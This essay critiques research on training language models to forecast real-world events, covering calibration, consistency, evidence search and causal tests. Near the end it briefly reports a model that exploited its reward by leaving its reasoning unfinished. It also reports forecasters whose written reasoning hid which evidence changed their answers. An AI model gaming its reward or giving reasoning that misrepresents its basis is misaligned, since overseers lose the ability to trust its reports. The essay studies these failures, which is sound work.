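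In an earlier version of their work, Chandak and colleagues describe this as a reduction in hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). They propose replacing the system's answer with "I do not know" when its stated probability is below 10%. Suppose a model answers 1,000 trivia questions, 100 of them correctly, and gives 600 of its answers a probability below 10%. If 590 of those 600 are wrong, the rule cuts the number of false answers from 900 to 310 but also removes ten right ones. Users would find such a model much more trustworthy, although it knows no more trivia than before.

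### Do the forecasts fit together?

Researchers can also look for a world model by checking whether a model's forecasts agree with each other. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues measure inconsistency by how much a bettor could win from the forecaster without risk. If a model gives both main parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, anyone can bet against both at those odds and be sure to profit. A second measure, called frequentist, treats the contradictions as statistical errors. Consistency can be checked immediately, even for forecasts of distant events, and Chandak and colleagues checked it on questions that run to 2028.

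The paper's main text reports improvements of 44% on the betting measure and 19% on the frequentist one, but its detailed table gives 15% and 4%, as does the accompanying forum post, *OpenForecaster*. The lower figures are the ones to use because they match the averages of the ten individual checks in the table. *Curating the Future*, the version for the 2026 ICML conference, still claims better consistency in its abstract but gives no number.

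| Check | Betting measure | Frequentist measure |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" is no likelier than A | −75% | −42% |
| If A implies B, B is at least as likely | −67% | −39% |
| Same question, reworded | −33% | −17% |
| A, and B given A, fit "A and B" | −15% | −2% |
| The same with three events in a chain | −3% | +1% |
| A and "not A" add up to 100% | +46% | +37% |

Negative numbers mean fewer contradictions. The last row is surprising because the model got considerably worse at the simplest check.

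A general lowering of probabilities would produce much the same pattern. Suppose a model gives an event 60%, the same event worded differently 50%, and its opposite 50%. The two wordings differ by 10 points, and the event and its opposite add up to 110%. Multiplying every forecast by 0.7 gives 42%, 35% and 35%. The wordings then differ by only 7 points, which looks like a 30% improvement, but the event and its opposite add up to 77%, so that error grows from 10 points to 23. Most of the other checks also improve automatically when all the numbers shrink. The two checks in the table that use "given A" multiply probabilities, so they need not improve much, and they barely moved on the frequentist measure.

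The published averages don't show whether OpenForecaster lowered its forecasts in this way, though it would be natural for it to learn to do so from training in which most of its answers were wrong. Either way, a mixed result with a large deterioration in the simplest check is poor evidence that the model has a more coherent picture of the future. The checks closest to questions about causes, which involve the probability of one event given another, are also inconclusive. Two barely changed. A third, which tests whether an event's probability is the correctly weighted average of its probabilities with and without another event, improved by 18% on the betting measure and 19% on the frequentist one.

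### The missing comparisons

Two comparisons would settle much of this. One is between training a model on the Brier score and using an external recalibrator, a separate program that learns from past outcomes how to correct the model's stated probabilities without changing the model. In their August 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues call for this test, with the same data, model and computing budget for both methods. They warn that otherwise training may get the credit for fixing a distortion that a simpler calibrator could have removed.

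Xu and colleagues describe one recalibrator that did better than training a model specifically to forecast. It uses the text of each forecast as well as the probability, so it can correct different forecasts by different amounts. This makes it more powerful than Platt scaling, but also makes calibration harder to separate from discrimination. Suppose a model gives every forecast a probability of 70%, and is right 90% of the time on elections and 50% on sport. A recalibrator that can tell the two subjects apart will change these forecasts to 90% and 50%. AUROC across the whole set will rise, even though the recalibrator has learned only how reliable the model is on each subject and nothing about any election.

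A recalibrator of this kind can't explain why OpenForecaster gets more names right, because it doesn't change the names. To test whether the forecasting training explains them, OpenForecaster should be compared with a model given continued pretraining on the same articles. This model would be the same Qwen3-8B, trained to predict the next token of the 248,000 source articles, which end in April 2025. It would then take the same test with the same passages in the prompt. Chandak and colleagues report neither this comparison nor one with the recalibrator.

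| Possible source of the gain | Comparison with the trained forecaster |
|---|---|
| Correcting stated confidence | Untrained model with a recalibrator fitted to the same outcomes |
| Less variation between runs | Untrained model, averaged over several runs |
| Learning the format, or guessing more | Model rewarded only for naming somebody in the required form |
| Picking up recent facts | Continued pretraining on the source articles, plus the recalibrator |

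In the last comparison, the extra next-token training could damage the model's ability to follow instructions and reason, so developers might have to restore these abilities with a little ordinary training afterwards. If the resulting model named as many winners as OpenForecaster, the accuracy gain would seem to come from learning recent facts, and training on the articles would be a more efficient way to supply them. If OpenForecaster still named more, even though its rewards carried far less information than the full text, that would be good evidence that training on outcomes had improved its use of what it knows.

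Even then, we wouldn't know whether the model had become better at reasoning about politics or at reading the news passages in its prompt. In Chandak and colleagues' tests, adding those passages raised accuracy by 9 to 18% in models with no forecasting training.

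## How much of the gain comes from finding and reading evidence

A forecaster can improve by finding more useful articles or by drawing better conclusions from them, without knowing more about politics beforehand. If forecasting training mainly teaches these skills, that is what people who credit pretraining would expect. News passages clearly help even a model without such training. It is harder to say how much better a model gets at finding and reading evidence when it trains on outcomes.

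### Training on prepared research

Mantic's forecasting system works in two stages. For a question such as "Will the United States attack Venezuela before 2026?", research agents look for signs of a military build-up in the Caribbean, statements by Donald Trump and news of the Venezuelan economy, and condense what they find into a prompt. A second model then describes several scenarios in which the event could happen, each with a weight and a likely range of dates. Software uses these scenarios to calculate the probability that the event happens before the deadline.

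Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b for the second stage. Its agents finished researching all the training questions before training began, so the reward could not change how the system searches. Any improvement in how the model handles evidence must therefore have come from reading it better.

Training raised the model's score on Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general model, Gemini 3 Pro. Predicting the same base rate for every question scores 22.3. The model had made more than two-thirds of its total gain over that baseline before this training, with Mantic's research in its prompt. That favours the pretraining view, although the research contributed part of that earlier gain.

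The last 7 points could come from the model simply learning to lower all its probabilities. The base-rate score implies that about 23% of the test questions resolved yes. A forecaster who answered 37% to every question would score about 7 points less than one who answered 23%, so a model whose probabilities were about 14 percentage points too high could gain that much this way. Mantic's post gives only overall scores, which don't show whether this happened.

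Mantic also trained the model without the prepared research or the scenario tool. That run gained 3 points instead of 7 and never reached 38.6, so good research helped an untrained model more than training helped a model without research. The 3 points must have come from better-judged confidence or better use of stored knowledge, because the model had no articles to read. The other 4 points seem to have come from better reading, but they could also have come from learning to use the tool, because Mantic removed the research and the tool together. A run with the tool but no research would separate these two explanations.

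Some training prompts could also describe news from after the test events, because the training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025 and the test questions come from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025. This probably explains only a small part of the gain, since rewards carry so little information, but a stricter test would train only on questions from before the tournament.

The trained model's errors also differ from those of the leading general models. Mantic's best mixture of five forecasts takes two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. But averaging benefits from any disagreement between forecasters of similar skill. If two of them have the same Brier score and typically differ by 20 percentage points, their average scores 0.2²/4 = 0.01 better, whether they differ because of knowledge or random error. The trained model's place in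 the mixture therefore doesn't show that outcomes taught it something the others had not learned from text. Grok 4, which has no known forecasting training, was even harder to replace in the mixture than the trained model.

### Rewarding the search

Afifi and colleagues let their model search the web during training. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions and tested it on 265 later ones. It has up to ten turns per question, in which it can make three web searches, read pages and fetch financial data before submitting a probability. Its reward is 1 minus the Brier score, or 0.55 if it submits nothing.

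This reward trains search only indirectly, because GRPO reinforces every action in the better attempts, including the search queries. Suppose an article justifies moving a forecast from 50% to 70%. If the event happens, the attempt that found the article scores 0.16 higher than one that stayed at 50%. If it doesn't happen, that attempt scores 0.24 lower, and training discourages a good search. On average the article raises the score by 0.04, a gain that takes many questions to detect. Xu and colleagues want reports on such training to state which actions receive credit. Here every action in an attempt receives the same credit, whether or not it helped.

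Search also makes leakage more harmful, because the reward reinforces any query that turns up the outcome. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searched Brave for pages from January 2026 and got one that named the medallists of an Olympic race held in February. Afifi and colleagues guard against this by blocking some sites, checking dates and having another model, Claude Haiku, judge every result. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by training on questions about the following day, whose outcomes nobody knows yet. It reports that three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds, but this doesn't by itself show that they searched better.

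After training, Afifi and colleagues' model submitted a forecast for nearly 100% of the questions, up from 79%. The reward is enough to explain this increase, since a forecast of 50% always earns 0.75 and submitting nothing earns 0.55. Search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. Because the limit was three searches, the system must have refused an average of at least 0.8 attempts per question before training, about half of the reduction. The model also stopped repeating searches that had returned nothing. These habits save time and money but require no knowledge of world events.

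Most of the improvement in calibration doesn't seem to depend on search. Calibration error fell by 31%, from 0.185 to 0.128, and in a run with search switched off it fell by 39%, from 0.170 to 0.103. Afifi and colleagues connect the first drop with better discipline in handling evidence, but the model in the second run had no search results, so it can't have learned to read them more carefully. The comparison is rough, because the error covers only submitted forecasts and the untrained model left many questions unanswered.

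### A winning score worse than 50%

Afifi and colleagues' main result is that their model beat four leading general models, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, which is better than every model in the comparison. Afifi and colleagues also score a declined question as 0.25, so declining every question would have given the same result.

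The 0.002 lead over Opus is far too small to distinguish from luck. If the two models' forecasts usually differed by 15 percentage points, luck alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.009 on 265 questions.

The models may have known something about these questions despite their scores. The questions were chosen to be hard, with market prices between 10% and 90%, and overconfidence could have hidden some ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If Opus's forecasts were typically 30 percentage points away from 50%, moving each one halfway towards 50% would improve its score from 0.256 to about 0.23, well ahead of the trained model, without any further research.

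The ranking may therefore mostly reflect caution about giving extreme probabilities. On the 104 questions where the market price was between 30% and 70%, the trained model scored 0.274, Opus 0.281 and the weakest model 0.319. Afifi and colleagues take the wider gaps as a sign that training helps most where forecasters must rely on their own research. But all of these scores are even further above 0.25, and a model that had only learned to be more cautious would show the same pattern.

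One of their examples does show useful reading. The model had to forecast, as of 11 June 2026, whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June. Its first searches covered the 2018 withdrawal from the nuclear deal and Trump's 2024 campaign, and its probability fell from 15% to 8%. Then it found an April 2026 article about current negotiations and jumped to 75%. It then read that the talks went through mediators, compared this with the rule that Trump had to be present in person, and settled on 20%. No such meeting took place. Opus used more up-to-date search queries, also found that the talks were indirect, and forecast 35%.

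The trained model scored better even though it began by searching as if Trump's election were still undecided. It tracked current events poorly but made up for this by carefully reading one article and the question's rules.

### Copying the market

Afifi and colleagues hid market prices from the models in their main test. A market price is a forecast that combines what many traders know, and the prices scored 0.189 on these questions. When the models could look up the prices, they all scored between 0.186 and 0.215, and none reliably beat the prices themselves.

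Hiding the price made the general models' Brier scores worse by 0.055 to 0.075, and the Qwen model's by about 0.04, whether or not it had been trained. Afifi and colleagues describe this effect as several times larger than any training effect they measured, so training probably improved the Brier score by less than 0.02. Showing the price can also reverse a ranking, because Opus would then score 0.20 or better and the trained model about 0.21.

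Copying a good market price is a sensible way to forecast, but it requires no model of wars or elections. A high score achieved with prices visible is therefore almost no evidence of a world model, and training with prices visible would mainly reward copying. Forecasters can also copy betting odds quoted in news articles, though this is a weaker shortcut.

### Separating the searcher from the reader

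*AlphaBet* (October 2026) is the best attempt to measure where the gain comes from. It trained GLM-4.5-Air to search a dated news archive and forecast the same event at several dates before it was settled. The training data came from *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a collection of Polymarket questions with matching search tools. The training set had 1,028 events and 3,965 event-date pairs, and the test set had 230 later events.

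Most questions had more than two possible answers, so the Brier score adds up the squared errors over all of them and runs from 0 to 2. Giving every answer the same probability scores 0.771. Training improved the model's score from 0.731 to 0.626 and its accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger general model, scored 0.624. On another test, FutureX, training improved the model's score from 0.612 to 0.528.

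The team then gave the articles that each version of the model had found to other models, which had to forecast from them without searching. If a model scores better with one version's articles than with another's, that indicates the first version searched better. When two models forecast from the same articles, a higher score indicates better reading or better-judged confidence.

| Reader | Articles found by untrained model | Articles found by trained model | No articles |
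|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

All four readers did better with the trained model's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. The model had learned to find evidence that is useful to any reader, which is the clearest sign in these experiments that outcome rewards can improve search. But the improvement is small compared with the trained reader's lead over the untrained one, which was about 0.06 when both had the same articles and 0.035 when neither had any.

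These figures allow a rough division of the whole gain from 0.731 to 0.626:

| Source of the improvement | Brier score | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model rereads its own articles in a fresh prompt | 0.029 | 28% |
| Trained model forecasts better without articles | 0.035 | 33% |
| Trained model gains more from the same articles | 0.025 | 24% |
| Trained model finds better articles | 0.014 | 13% |
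| Remainder | 0.002 | 2% |

The first row shows how much the untrained model lost by searching and forecasting in one go. Some of this loss comes from a difference in scoring. The main test gave an unusable answer a 2, the worst possible score, while the reading test treated it as a forecast of equal probabilities. If just over 2% of the untrained model's forecasts were unusable, the scoring difference would explain the entire row.

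The gain in the second row looks more like better calibration than more knowledge. Without articles, the model scored 0.801 before training, worse than assigning equal probabilities, and 0.765 after training, about the same as assigning equal probabilities. A clearly better score was possible from the question alone, since GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.725, although its training data run closer to the test events.

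Finding and reading evidence together account for a little over a third of the gain by this estimate. The estimate comes from one model and one training run, and the third row could also include some gain from better calibration, since a model may be most overconfident just after reading a striking article. The estimate also covers only the gain from training. The articles helped more than the training did, improving the untrained reader by 0.10 and the trained one by 0.14.

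GPT-5.6 Terra forecast about as well from the untrained model's articles as the trained model did from its own. A stronger general model can therefore make up for a lack of forecasting training, as people who credit pretraining would expect. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports similar evidence from Metaculus's live tournaments, where the biggest difference between automated forecasters was whether they used a frontier model.

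Some of the gain is available without training. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) makes an ordinary model keep a running summary of its evidence and current probability. *AlphaBet* applied this system to untrained GLM-4.5-Air and averaged four runs. The score rose to 0.671, and the increase was more than half of what training achieved. On FutureX, the increase was only about a quarter of what training achieved.

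Training on prepared passages, however, transferred badly to forecasting with search. The team trained another copy of GLM-4.5-Air using Chandak and colleagues' method, then gave it the search tools. The trained copy made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model, and its Brier score was 0.765, worse than before training. That score is partly an artefact, because the copy named only one answer and the test spread the rest of the probability evenly over the others. But the drop in searching suggests that a model trained on ready-made evidence may not learn to look for more.

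The team also compared training on several dates per event with training on one. Both runs learned from the same 1,028 outcomes, but the multi-date run scored 0.626 and the single-date run 0.668, where lower is better. The gap was largest more than two weeks before an event was settled. Since the outcomes were the same, the multi-date model may have learned how much weight to give early evidence compared with late evidence. Overfitting could also explain the gap, because the single-date run repeated each example about four times as often in the same amount of training.

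### Updating as the news arrives

*AlphaBet*'s best version starts afresh at each date, whereas human forecasters usually revise their previous forecast when something happens. *FutureSim* tests whether AI agents can do the same. It uses an archive of 7.4 million articles to replay the news day by day from 24 December 2025 to 28 March 2026. The agents can search everything published so far and revise their forecasts on 330 questions, such as who will be sworn in as Nepal's prime minister. Goel and colleagues tested only off-the-shelf models, so the results show what general models can do without being trained to forecast.

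The best agent, based on GPT 5.5, named the right answer on about 25% of the questions. The figure is low partly because the team removed questions that models could already answer from older news. More interesting is how the accuracy changed with the evidence:

- 17.9% when the agent received no new articles after the first day;
- 24.8% when news arrived daily and the agent updated its forecasts;
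- 31.2% when the agent answered each question afresh, one day before it was settled.

The last two figures show that the agent failed to use some of the evidence it could have found. It may have stuck too closely to old forecasts or neglected some questions while working on others, since in the final setting it considered each question separately.

Another experiment points to the first explanation. Goel and colleagues started several agents from the poor initial forecasts of the weakest one, Qwen3.6 Plus. None of them recovered even to the score for making no forecasts, although stronger agents had beaten that score when starting from their own forecasts. As questions were settled, the agents received feedback that their forecasts were scoring badly. They also tended to treat their earlier notes as established facts.

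Agents without any memory did worse, so notes were still useful on balance. In *AlphaBet*, the version with a notebook did about as well as the one without (0.630 and 0.626), possibly because training didn't reward the model for writing notes that improved later forecasts.

*FutureSim* also suggests that searching matters more than *AlphaBet*'s 13% implies. When Goel and colleagues replaced the agent's own research with a single search for the question's title, accuracy fell by about half. The two results are compatible because *AlphaBet* compares a trained searcher with an untrained one that already makes a dozen tool calls, while *FutureSim* compares a similar untrained searcher with one limited to that single search. General models apparently know how to do most of the useful searching before any forecasting training.

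### Does knowing where to look require a causal model?

An agent can't read everything, so it has to guess which facts would change its forecast. Someone who looks for troop movements before forecasting an attack seems to understand what an attack requires. The search agent in *Hindcast* (2026), a test that replays prediction markets, similarly starts with queries about factors that plausibly drive the outcome. If outcome rewards made a model better at picking such factors, they would arguably have taught it something about causes, and *AlphaBet*'s better articles would be modest evidence for that.

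The opposing answer is that evidence only has to be *correlated* with the outcome to be useful. *AlphaBet* measures an article's value mathematically by how much it changes the probability of the outcome, regardless of whether it identifies a cause. One of Han and colleagues' sample questions asks whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F on a given day. The best search is for a weather forecast, which a model can look up without understanding the atmosphere. For Polymarket questions, the most valuable thing to look up is the market price, which doesn't cause any of the events.

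The same is true in the invented record of emergency loans. A forecaster who knows only the overall default rate of 30% scores 0.21, and looking up whether a country took a loan improves the score to 0.17. The improvement is the same whether loans cause defaults or prevent them, so a reward for forecasting would teach a forecaster to look up loans whichever of the two it believes.

People also supply much of the strategy. *AlphaBet*'s prompt instructs the model to start with a base rate, divide the question into parts and check the source that will determine the answer. Pretraining text also contains many articles in which experts list the factors behind a coup or a default, and a model can search for these factors without having learned why they matter.

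For ordinary questions the second answer seems right. But an agent's choice of search can reveal its causal beliefs when someone changes the system from outside. Suppose the lender closes, so no country can borrow. The agent has to forecast defaults among 100 similar countries, half of which would have asked for a loan. If loans caused the earlier defaults, these countries now have the same 10% risk as the rest, and identifying them doesn't improve the forecast. If loans prevented defaults, their risk is 80%, and identifying them improves the Brier score by 0.12. Two agents with identical records but different explanations would then have reason to search for different things, and an observer could infer from their queries which explanation each relied on.

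## How forecasters fare on interventions, new fields and checks of their reasoning

Predictions about hypothetical changes to real events are hard to test because researchers often can't make the change. They can't, for example, close an international lender to find out which of two forecasters understands defaults. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model of prediction markets that accepts a hypothetical event as input, but warns that the differences it measures are conditional, not counterfactual. In a computer game, by contrast, researchers can save the state of play, change one thing and continue from both versions.

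### One change in a strategy game

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests forecasters on Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which software-controlled civilizations found cities, develop technologies and fight. A forecaster gets a report on the game at turn 60, with about 300 lines of tables and histories and a few maps. It then forecasts the state of the game for turns 90, 120 and so on up to 270. There are 4,655 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the Komi civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. Another 2,310 questions ask for a number, which the forecaster gives as five points on a probability distribution.

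The nine general models that Lee and colleagues compare most closely could all read the report almost perfectly, but their forecasts were much weaker. Their average Brier scores on the yes-or-no questions ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The nine models averaged 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for those 210 turns ahead.

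A companion paper, *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), points out that models can do well in this game by extending regular trends, but fail when they are too confident that a trend will last. According to Lee and colleagues, about half of the treasuries at the longest horizons ended up below the forecasts' 10th percentile, when only a tenth should have.

Ten people also tried 24 of the numerical questions. Their combined forecast had an error of 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 from spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. Lee and colleagues treat this only as a check that people can do the task, so it doesn't show how models compare with people.

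The researchers switched a civilization's government to a republic in one intervention and added 500 gold to its treasury in another. They then compared two forecasts from each model, made with and without information about the change, with the outcome in the altered game. For all nine models, the forecasts made with this information were better on average, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

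This standard is easy to meet, because a forecaster told that a treasury has 500 more gold can add 500 to its forecast without understanding the game's economy. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 on the ordinary questions, 0.165 when the prompt described a change that made no difference, and 0.360 when it described the switch to a republic. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model responds to the content of the change, not just to the word "if". That seems right, but 0.360 is much worse than the score for always answering 50%, so either the model misjudged the effects badly or the altered game was far harder to predict.

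Lee and colleagues call the interventions a demonstration rather than a full test. They tested about thirty general models, none of them trained in forecasting.

### Equal forecasts, different answers about effects

In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in the same game, with 475 worlds, eleven general models and eleven types of intervention, such as destroying cities or making a civilization more aggressive. They continued each saved game once unchanged, once with a real change and once with a placebo, a change too small or too irrelevant to matter much. For example, the real change to a civilization's aggression added 90 to the setting, and the placebo added 3.

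They scored whether each model predicted the direction of an effect correctly, and how close it came to the size:

$$\text{size score} = 1-\frac{\sum|\text{predicted effect}-\text{actual effect}|}{\sum|\text{actual effect}|}$$

If a change causes a civilization to lose 10 cities and the model predicts a loss of 25, the error is 15 and the score is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5. A prediction of no effect would score 0.

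The table shows six of the eleven models, with a second entry for GPT-5.6 Sol using tools and a manual. The manual combines the rules of the game with patterns that Li and colleagues found in 447 other worlds. The second column shows how much smaller each forecaster's errors on ordinary numerical questions were than the errors from extending the latest trend.

| Forecaster | Error reduction, ordinary forecasts | Direction of effect right | Size score |
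|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 37% | 57% | −0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 61% | −0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 65% | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 63% | −0.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21% | 64% | −0.61 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3% | 57% | −0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with manual | 37% | 76% | +0.13 |

GLM-5.3 and the assisted GPT-5.6 Sol made equally accurate ordinary forecasts, but GLM-5.3 got the direction of an effect right 57% of the time and the assisted Sol 76%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The experiment produced the situation described in the emergency-loan example.

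Li and colleagues conclude that today's models are "competent trend extrapolators but weak causal simulators". Their results are slightly more favorable to forecasting than that conclusion suggests. Across the eleven models, the rank correlation between ordinary forecasting and the size score is about 0.75, so better forecasters also tended to make smaller errors about effects. The correlation with getting the direction right is only about 0.27, which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

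The size score is a poor measure of causal knowledge, though, because it favors models that change their forecasts only slightly. A model that never changed its forecasts in response to an intervention would score 0, better than all eleven models. Most of the eleven overreacted, changing their forecasts about as much for placebos as for real changes. Forecasting training often makes models more cautious, so it might raise the size score without improving their causal knowledge. Whether forecasts move in the right direction is a better test, because caution alone doesn't improve the result.

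The manual helped a great deal, which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked knowledge of the game more than the ability to reason about it. The result doesn't clearly favour either side. This knowledge came as text, as people who credit pretraining can point out, but the patterns from other worlds came from watching how games turned out.

Li and colleagues also tested whether better forecasters give better advice, as the Metal Ivy post claims. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next played the game, and four advisers suggested changes to its plans. The advisers were a second copy of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Advice from GPT-5.6 Sol raised the civilization's score by 1.40 points compared with letting the player review its own plan, and advice from Claude Opus 5 raised it by 1.28. Advice from Kimi K3 lowered it by 0.66, although Kimi K3 made better ordinary forecasts than GPT-5.6 Sol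 or Claude Opus 5. In one game, the player mistook a possible loss for a certain one. Opus corrected this and had the player spend its remaining gold on a single fortified defender, which saved two cities. Because the test included only four advisers, these differences are weak evidence about models in general.

### Right forecasts and right reasons

Outside a game, researchers can at least check whether a model that predicted an event correctly had good reasons. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 345 resolved questions, such as whether ChatGPT would reach a billion users by a certain date. The model answers as of a date halfway through the period when the question was open, and can search only articles from before that date. It submits a probability, its sources and, in some settings, a diagram of the events it expects to lead to the outcome.

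After the question resolves, another AI system reads the later coverage and draws its own diagram of what led to the outcome. Chi and colleagues use this hindsight diagram to look for three ways of being right for bad reasons:

- *Recall.* They drop any question that opened before the model's knowledge cutoff. Without search, GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of questions correctly before this filter and 52.7% after it.
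- *Invented or irrelevant evidence.* They count how many of the model's sources also appear in the evidence behind the hindsight diagram.
- *Unsupported causal stories.* They take the five most important events in the hindsight diagram and count how many appear in the model's own, with a date at most seven days off.

They tested six general models on up to 120 questions each. The table gives averages after the filter for recall.

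| Setting | Accuracy | Key events found, right / wrong forecasts | Relevant sources, right / wrong forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 58.7% | | |
| Memory and diagram | 56.6% | 5.1% / 4.7% | |
| Search | 68.8% | | 63.7% / 61.5% |
| Search and diagram | 64.4% | 10.8% / 8.0% | 62.6% / 48.0% |
| Search up to the day before | 74.7% | 15.0% / 12.9% | 70.1% / 64.8% |

Searching improved accuracy, but drawing a diagram of causes did not. In the setting with both search and a diagram, right forecasts used clearly better sources than wrong ones, but the two barely differed in the causes they named. Right forecasts included about 0.54 of the five key events on average, and wrong ones about 0.40. A right forecast is therefore weak evidence that the model had identified what mattered.

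The figures are low partly because the matching is strict and because some key events happened after the forecast date, so the model would have had to predict them too. They don't mean that nine out of ten causal stories were false. The hindsight diagrams also contain errors. Human reviewers approved 68% of the 492 events they checked and rejected 23% for factual errors, including 26 events that they labelled as fabricated and could not verify as described. A model can therefore lose credit for leaving out an event that never happened. The reviewers did not check every causal link, and nobody can rerun history to test whether an event mattered.

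*SocietyBench* (2026) instead replaces the names in real sequences of events and shifts the dates, so that a model can't recognise the events and rely on recall. This would be a useful test for a model trained to forecast, because knowing who recently took office would no longer help.

### Knowing science and predicting its progress

If forecasting draws on a general model of the world, a system that understands a field should be able to predict what will happen in it. Science is a good place to check this because general-purpose AI models know a lot about it. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 17,429 questions about 4,760 advances that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. The questions cover whether each advance will happen by a given date, which technical approach will achieve it,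 how one might achieve it, and when it will appear.

In one advance, published in December 2025, a certain type of compound strengthened opioids' pain relief in mice without worsening the drugs' effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 predicted that this probably would not happen by that month, chose the wrong approach out of four, and gave November 2029 as the date.

GPT-5.4 picked the right approach for 79% of advances after its knowledge cutoff, compared with 25% expected from guessing. It scored 49% on predicting whether an advance would happen. All six models in the study scored between 45% and 53% on this question, below the 57% they would have scored by always answering "no". GPT-5.4's guesses about dates were 9.5 months late on average, and GPT-4o's were three years late. Llama 3.3 was the worst of the six at picking approaches and the best at dates, but the models had different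 cutoffs, so they were not all tested on the same advances.

Wu and colleagues conclude that scientific reasoning and scientific forecasting are different abilities. The gap in performance between picking an approach and judging whether an advance will happen supports this, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks.

On questions about whether an advance would happen, GPT-5.4 scored about 50% for advances that came before its cutoff, no better than for later ones. Its training text could have covered the earlier advances, so predicting the future can't be the only difficulty. The questions include slightly altered versions of real findings, which may be hard to tell from the real ones even for someone who has read about the field.

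The predicted dates are too late partly because of how the advances were selected. Suppose 100 advances are each equally likely to arrive at any time in the next five years. The best single guess for each is two and a half years from now. If someone builds a test after one year, it will include only the 20 or so advances that have already arrived. Those took six months on average, so the best guess will look two years late.

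Wu and colleagues also let the models search. For the dates GPT-5.4 predicted, search limited to material from before the cutoff raised the score by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and unrestricted search raised it by another 0.44. They call the 0.44 increase a forecasting gap. But unrestricted search can find the publication itself, so even a forecaster with a very good model of science could not match it.

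A comparison with people is better evidence that these advances can be forecast. In a test on 100 advances in AI, people correctly predicted whether an advance would happen 73% of the time and GPT-4o 52.5% of the time, using the same documents. Wu and colleagues told the people to skip any advance they recognised, but some may have partly remembered the results. GPT-4o is also much older than the best models in the study.

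A general model can therefore be good at suggesting scientific mechanisms but bad at judging whether and when they will succeed. To judge that, it also needs a sense of how often plausible ideas work out and how long they take. Forecasting training rewards this, and it could also correct the models' overconfidence and their bias towards answering "yes" or "no". None of the six models had such training, so the study can't show how much it would help.

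Rewarding outcomes alone may not teach scientific reasoning. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), researchers initially tried to train a model only on whether it picked the better of two research ideas. The model exploited the reward and left its reasoning unfinished, so they had to train it on written examples of scientific argument first.

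### Answers that come before the reasoning

A model trained to forecast usually writes out its reasoning, which readers might use to check whether it works through causes and effects. Sarfati and colleagues tested how far this written reasoning can be trusted, mostly using Eternis-Forecaster 8B. The researchers came from the forecasting company Eternis and from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks.

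The model got 86 to 94% of questions right when the correct answer appeared in the news passages in its prompt, compared with 26 to 33% when it did not. Sarfati and colleagues infer that the model retrieves answers from the prompt more than it guesses from what it learned in training. Part of the gap may arise because questions are easier when reporters have already named the likely answer.

Recognising a name in the prompt also can't explain most of the model's correct answers. It gets about 37% of the test questions right. If it gets 90% right when the answer is in the prompt and 30% right otherwise, the answer is in the prompt for only about 12% of questions, and roughly 70% of its correct answers come from the other questions. Those answers may still involve little forecasting. For example, one test question asked where the second leg of a football tie between Rangers and Club Brugge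 would take place. The prompt contained no articles, but anyone who knows Club Brugge's stadium has a good chance of being right.

Sarfati and colleagues tested when the model settles on an answer by making a larger version, with 32 billion parameters, answer immediately with its reasoning left blank. The immediate answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the test questions. Its confidence was also nearly the same. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and ended with the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

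They then removed news articles from the 8B model's prompts one at a time. This changed the model's stated probability by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it does between two runs on the same prompt, so a reader would not have known from it that the article mattered.

The true figure could be lower, because some of the 460 articles may not have mattered. Each comparison is between the average of three runs with the article and the average of three without. If the model's stated probability typically varies by about 6.5 points from run to run, the two averages would differ by more than 5 points in 35% of comparisons by chance alone, which is the share Sarfati and colleagues observed. Their measure of the reasoning is also rough, since it compares the overlap of words and characters and could miss a change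 in one crucial sentence.

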